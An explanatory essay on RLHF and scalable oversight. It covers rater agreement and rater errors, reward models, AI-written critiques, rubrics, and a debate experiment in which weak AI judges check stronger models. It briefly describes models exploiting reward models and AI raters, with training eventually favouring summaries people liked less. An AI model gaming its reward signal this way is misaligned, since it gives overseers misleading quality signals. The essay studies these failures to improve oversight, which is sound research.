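| Project | Demonstrations | Comparisons | How often raters preferred the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (2020) | About 117,000 existing summaries | 64,832 | About 70%, against the existing summaries |
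| WebGPT (2021) | About 6,000 | About 21,500 | 56%, against the demonstrators |
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 13,000 requests | Rankings for 33,000 requests | 73%, against a model trained only on demonstrations |

The InstructGPT rankings contain many more comparisons than the table shows. Ranking four answers produces six pairs and ranking nine produces 36, so the 33,000 requests yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But these pairs overlap a great deal, and when Ouyang and colleagues treated each as a separate data point, the reward model fit the training examples too closely and predicted new ones less well.

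Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama 2 models argued that people can usefully compare two written answers that are both better than anything they could write, just as non-artists can judge art. The analogy fits style better than facts, because a reader may be the best judge of whether a story is moving but not of whether a diagnosis is right.

All three results in the table come from raters, so they show that training on people's preferences produced answers people preferred. That is good evidence of success for a summary of a Reddit post, where the reader's opinion matters a lot. For a factual question, a mistake shared by raters would affect both the training and the test, so it wouldn't show up in the final score.

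Ouyang and colleagues found improvements on measures of truthfulness. For example, on tasks where the answer should use only information in the request, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A rater can check for this kind of error by rereading the request.

### Agreement between raters

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, and a separate group who had produced none of the training data agreed on 77%. Contractors comparing Reddit summaries agreed 72% of the time.

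Agreement between raters is weak evidence of accuracy, as it is for committees that review conference papers. If two raters make mistakes independently, they will agree on 73% of comparisons (0.84² + 0.16²) whether each picks the better answer 84% of the time or only 16% of the time.

Combining judgements from several raters reduces the effect of mistakes they make independently. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three contractors, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. They still usually paid for only one judgement per comparison, to cover more summaries.

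Raters can disagree without any of them making a mistake. In one case, they compared two summaries of a Reddit post by a bride-to-be who was anxious about shopping for a dress without her mother. One summary covered more of the post but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but left out most of her situation. Four raters preferred the inaccurate summary and three preferred the accurate one. A preference comparison records only the rater's choice, so the reward model gets no information about whether accuracy, coverage or style decided it.

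Instructions also affect that choice. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

### When the raters know less than the experts

In an earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues (2019), contractors gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. The contractors tended to prefer summaries that copied text from the original, and a model trained on their ratings learned to copy a lot.

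Stiennon and colleagues avoided a repeat by training their contractors closely. Before seeing a post, contractors wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. The researchers gave contractors feedback when they disagreed with the researchers' judgments, and dismissed the worst performers. On one set of comparisons, contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. After discussing comparisons, the researchers agreed about 95% of the time.

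This approach is harder to use for expert-level answers. The researchers could read a Reddit post, decide which summary was better, and teach that standard to others in a few days or weeks. A doctor could likewise check a sample of laypeople's ratings of diagnoses and explain the mistakes. But the laypeople would only learn what a good diagnosis looks like, and would still lack the medical knowledge to tell whether the next one was right.

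Raters also miss errors even when they have everything they need to find them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked contractors to list the faults in summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries contained a flaw that another contractor had planted and tried to hide. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time when given eight criticisms written by an AI.

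With the AI's help, raters also scored ordinary model-written summaries lower. Working alone, they found a fault in 54% of these summaries and gave them an average of 5.6 out of 7. With the AI's criticisms, they found a fault in 78% and gave an average of 4.9. Some of the extra faults were trivial. But the people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the raters' criticisms valid when the raters had AI help and 73% when they didn't, so the raters hadn't simply accepted whatever the AI suggested.

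The raters listed faults in summaries rather than choosing between them, so the experiment doesn't directly measure a preference for well-written wrong answers. But a rater who misses a flaw can judge only by what remains, such as how clear and complete the answer seems. The task should have been easier than judging expert-level work, because the raters had the text in front of them, needed no specialist knowledge, had no time limit, and only had to find faults.

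### Producing, judging and criticising

Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities of the models themselves. They had a model write two answers and measured how good the result was in each of these cases:

- Producing: take one of the two answers at random.
- Judging: take the answer that the model considers less likely to be flawed.
- Criticising: have the model criticise both answers, and take the one with the less serious faults, according to a person who checks the criticisms.

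A model that can't judge answers at all will choose no better than chance. But judging answers beat producing them on every task that the models could do at least some of the time. This supports the view that judging is easier, at least for a model judging its own work.

Criticising gave less consistent results. For summaries, models did better when they chose an answer themselves than when a person chose one using their criticisms, and this gap didn't shrink in larger models. The criticisms worked better for addition and reading-comprehension questions. The gap on summaries may mean that a model has information about an answer's quality that it doesn't put into words, which would limit how much its criticisms can help a rater. Some of that information may be of little use anyway. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the style of a contractor who often writes flawed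 summaries, without having noticed any particular flaw.

They also warn that evaluating an answer is not always easier than writing one. To judge a plan for dealing with climate change, a rater may need to answer hard economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. Splitting the judgement into smaller questions leads back to the original problem.

### Why a reward model can be worth the detour

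Developers can train a model on comparisons without a reward model, by directly making the preferred answers more likely and the others less likely. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under idealised conditions, training with or without a reward model produces the same final model. The reward model learns only from the comparisons, so it can't add information to them.

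In practice, adding a round of training with a reward model gives better results. When Swamy and colleagues did this for models that summarise posts, the win rate rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as the judge. Extra training steps, more prompts and a different source of comparisons did not explain the improvement.

Their explanation is that a rule for judging answers can be simpler than a method for producing them, and so can be learned from fewer examples. To judge a path through a maze, a model needs to learn only that the path must reach the exit without crossing a wall, whereas producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every point. The model can then practise by using the learned rule to score its own answers, and needs to consider only ways of answering that score well under some simple rule.

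If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this first by cutting the summaries to two words, which left little to plan, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. They then scored full-length summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a reference summary. A judge needs the reference summary to apply this score, and anyone who has it can copy it. The reward model gave no advantage here. The models had not reached the highest possible score, since further direct training still improved them slightly.

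These results support the idea that judging is easier to learn, but judging here means predicting which answer a rater would prefer. A rule for predicting this can be simple because raters have found a simple sign of quality, or because they rely on a superficial one, such as length. In the experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, length explained about a third of the advantage that their largest model had over one trained only on demonstrations. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

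The reward model's mistakes matter more as training continues. Stiennon and colleagues found that a little training against the reward model improved the summaries, but a lot made them worse, and eventually the model gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

### Automatic checks, rubrics and AI raters

By 2026, developers no longer need human judgments to train models on many tasks, because a program can run code against tests or compare a mathematics answer with a known solution. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and the reward depends on the answer. Good writing doesn't affect the result of such a check, but a right answer with faulty reasoning gets full marks. Someone also has to supply the solution or the tests. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward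 Stronger Models* reports that some tests in a set of coding problems didn't match the problem requirements.

Developers still rely heavily on expert ratings, AI ratings or both for tasks that can't be checked automatically, such as creative writing or designing experiments. Expert ratings are expensive and slow to collect, so they often apply to an older version of the model. AI ratings are cheap but less reliable, and a model in training can learn to exploit their weaknesses. Attempts to fix this often bring experts back to write rubrics listing what a good answer must contain.

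For the question about the boat, a rubric might give one point for saying that an acceptance is binding once posted and another for saying that a withdrawal counts only when it arrives. An AI rater or a layperson can check for both statements without knowing any contract law, but the lawyer who writes the rubric has to know the answer first. Rubrics therefore make ratings more reliable partly by bringing back written expert knowledge, which developers can reuse to rate any number of answers.

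Another option is to give an AI rater more help. The debate experiment, from May 2026, tested this with five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and the weaker one judged whether its answers were right. The judge saw one of the following:

- the answer alone
- the answer and the stronger model's arguments for it (open consultancy)
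- the answer, those arguments and the arguments of a critic, a second copy of the stronger model that could agree or disagree with the answer (debate)

The researchers scored the judges using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. If 70% of answers were right, a judge who accepted them all would score only 41%.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Debate compared with consultancy |
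|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

(With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points.)

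In the three pairs where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often after debate than after consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. On the puzzles, hearing only the case for an answer led judges to accept more right answers but also more wrong ones.

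In every pair, the stronger model was better at judging answers than at solving problems, with 76–91% of its verdicts correct but only 60–74% of the problems solved. Accepting every answer would have scored about the same as the solving rate, so the models could tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap between judging and solving didn't predict where debate would help. Debate helped only when the critic judged the answer more accurately than the weaker model did on its own.

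The judge also had to check what the critic wrote. In the three successful pairs, judges did their own checking in at least 90% of their correct verdicts after debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but in only 31% after debate, when it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. With five pairs, this pattern is only suggestive.

Judges did as well after seeing the critic's opening argument as after a full debate, so one independent criticism may be enough. The researchers measured only the accuracy of the labels and did not train a model on them. They chose tasks with automatic checks so that they could score the judges, and have not yet tested the method on open-ended work, where developers need it most.
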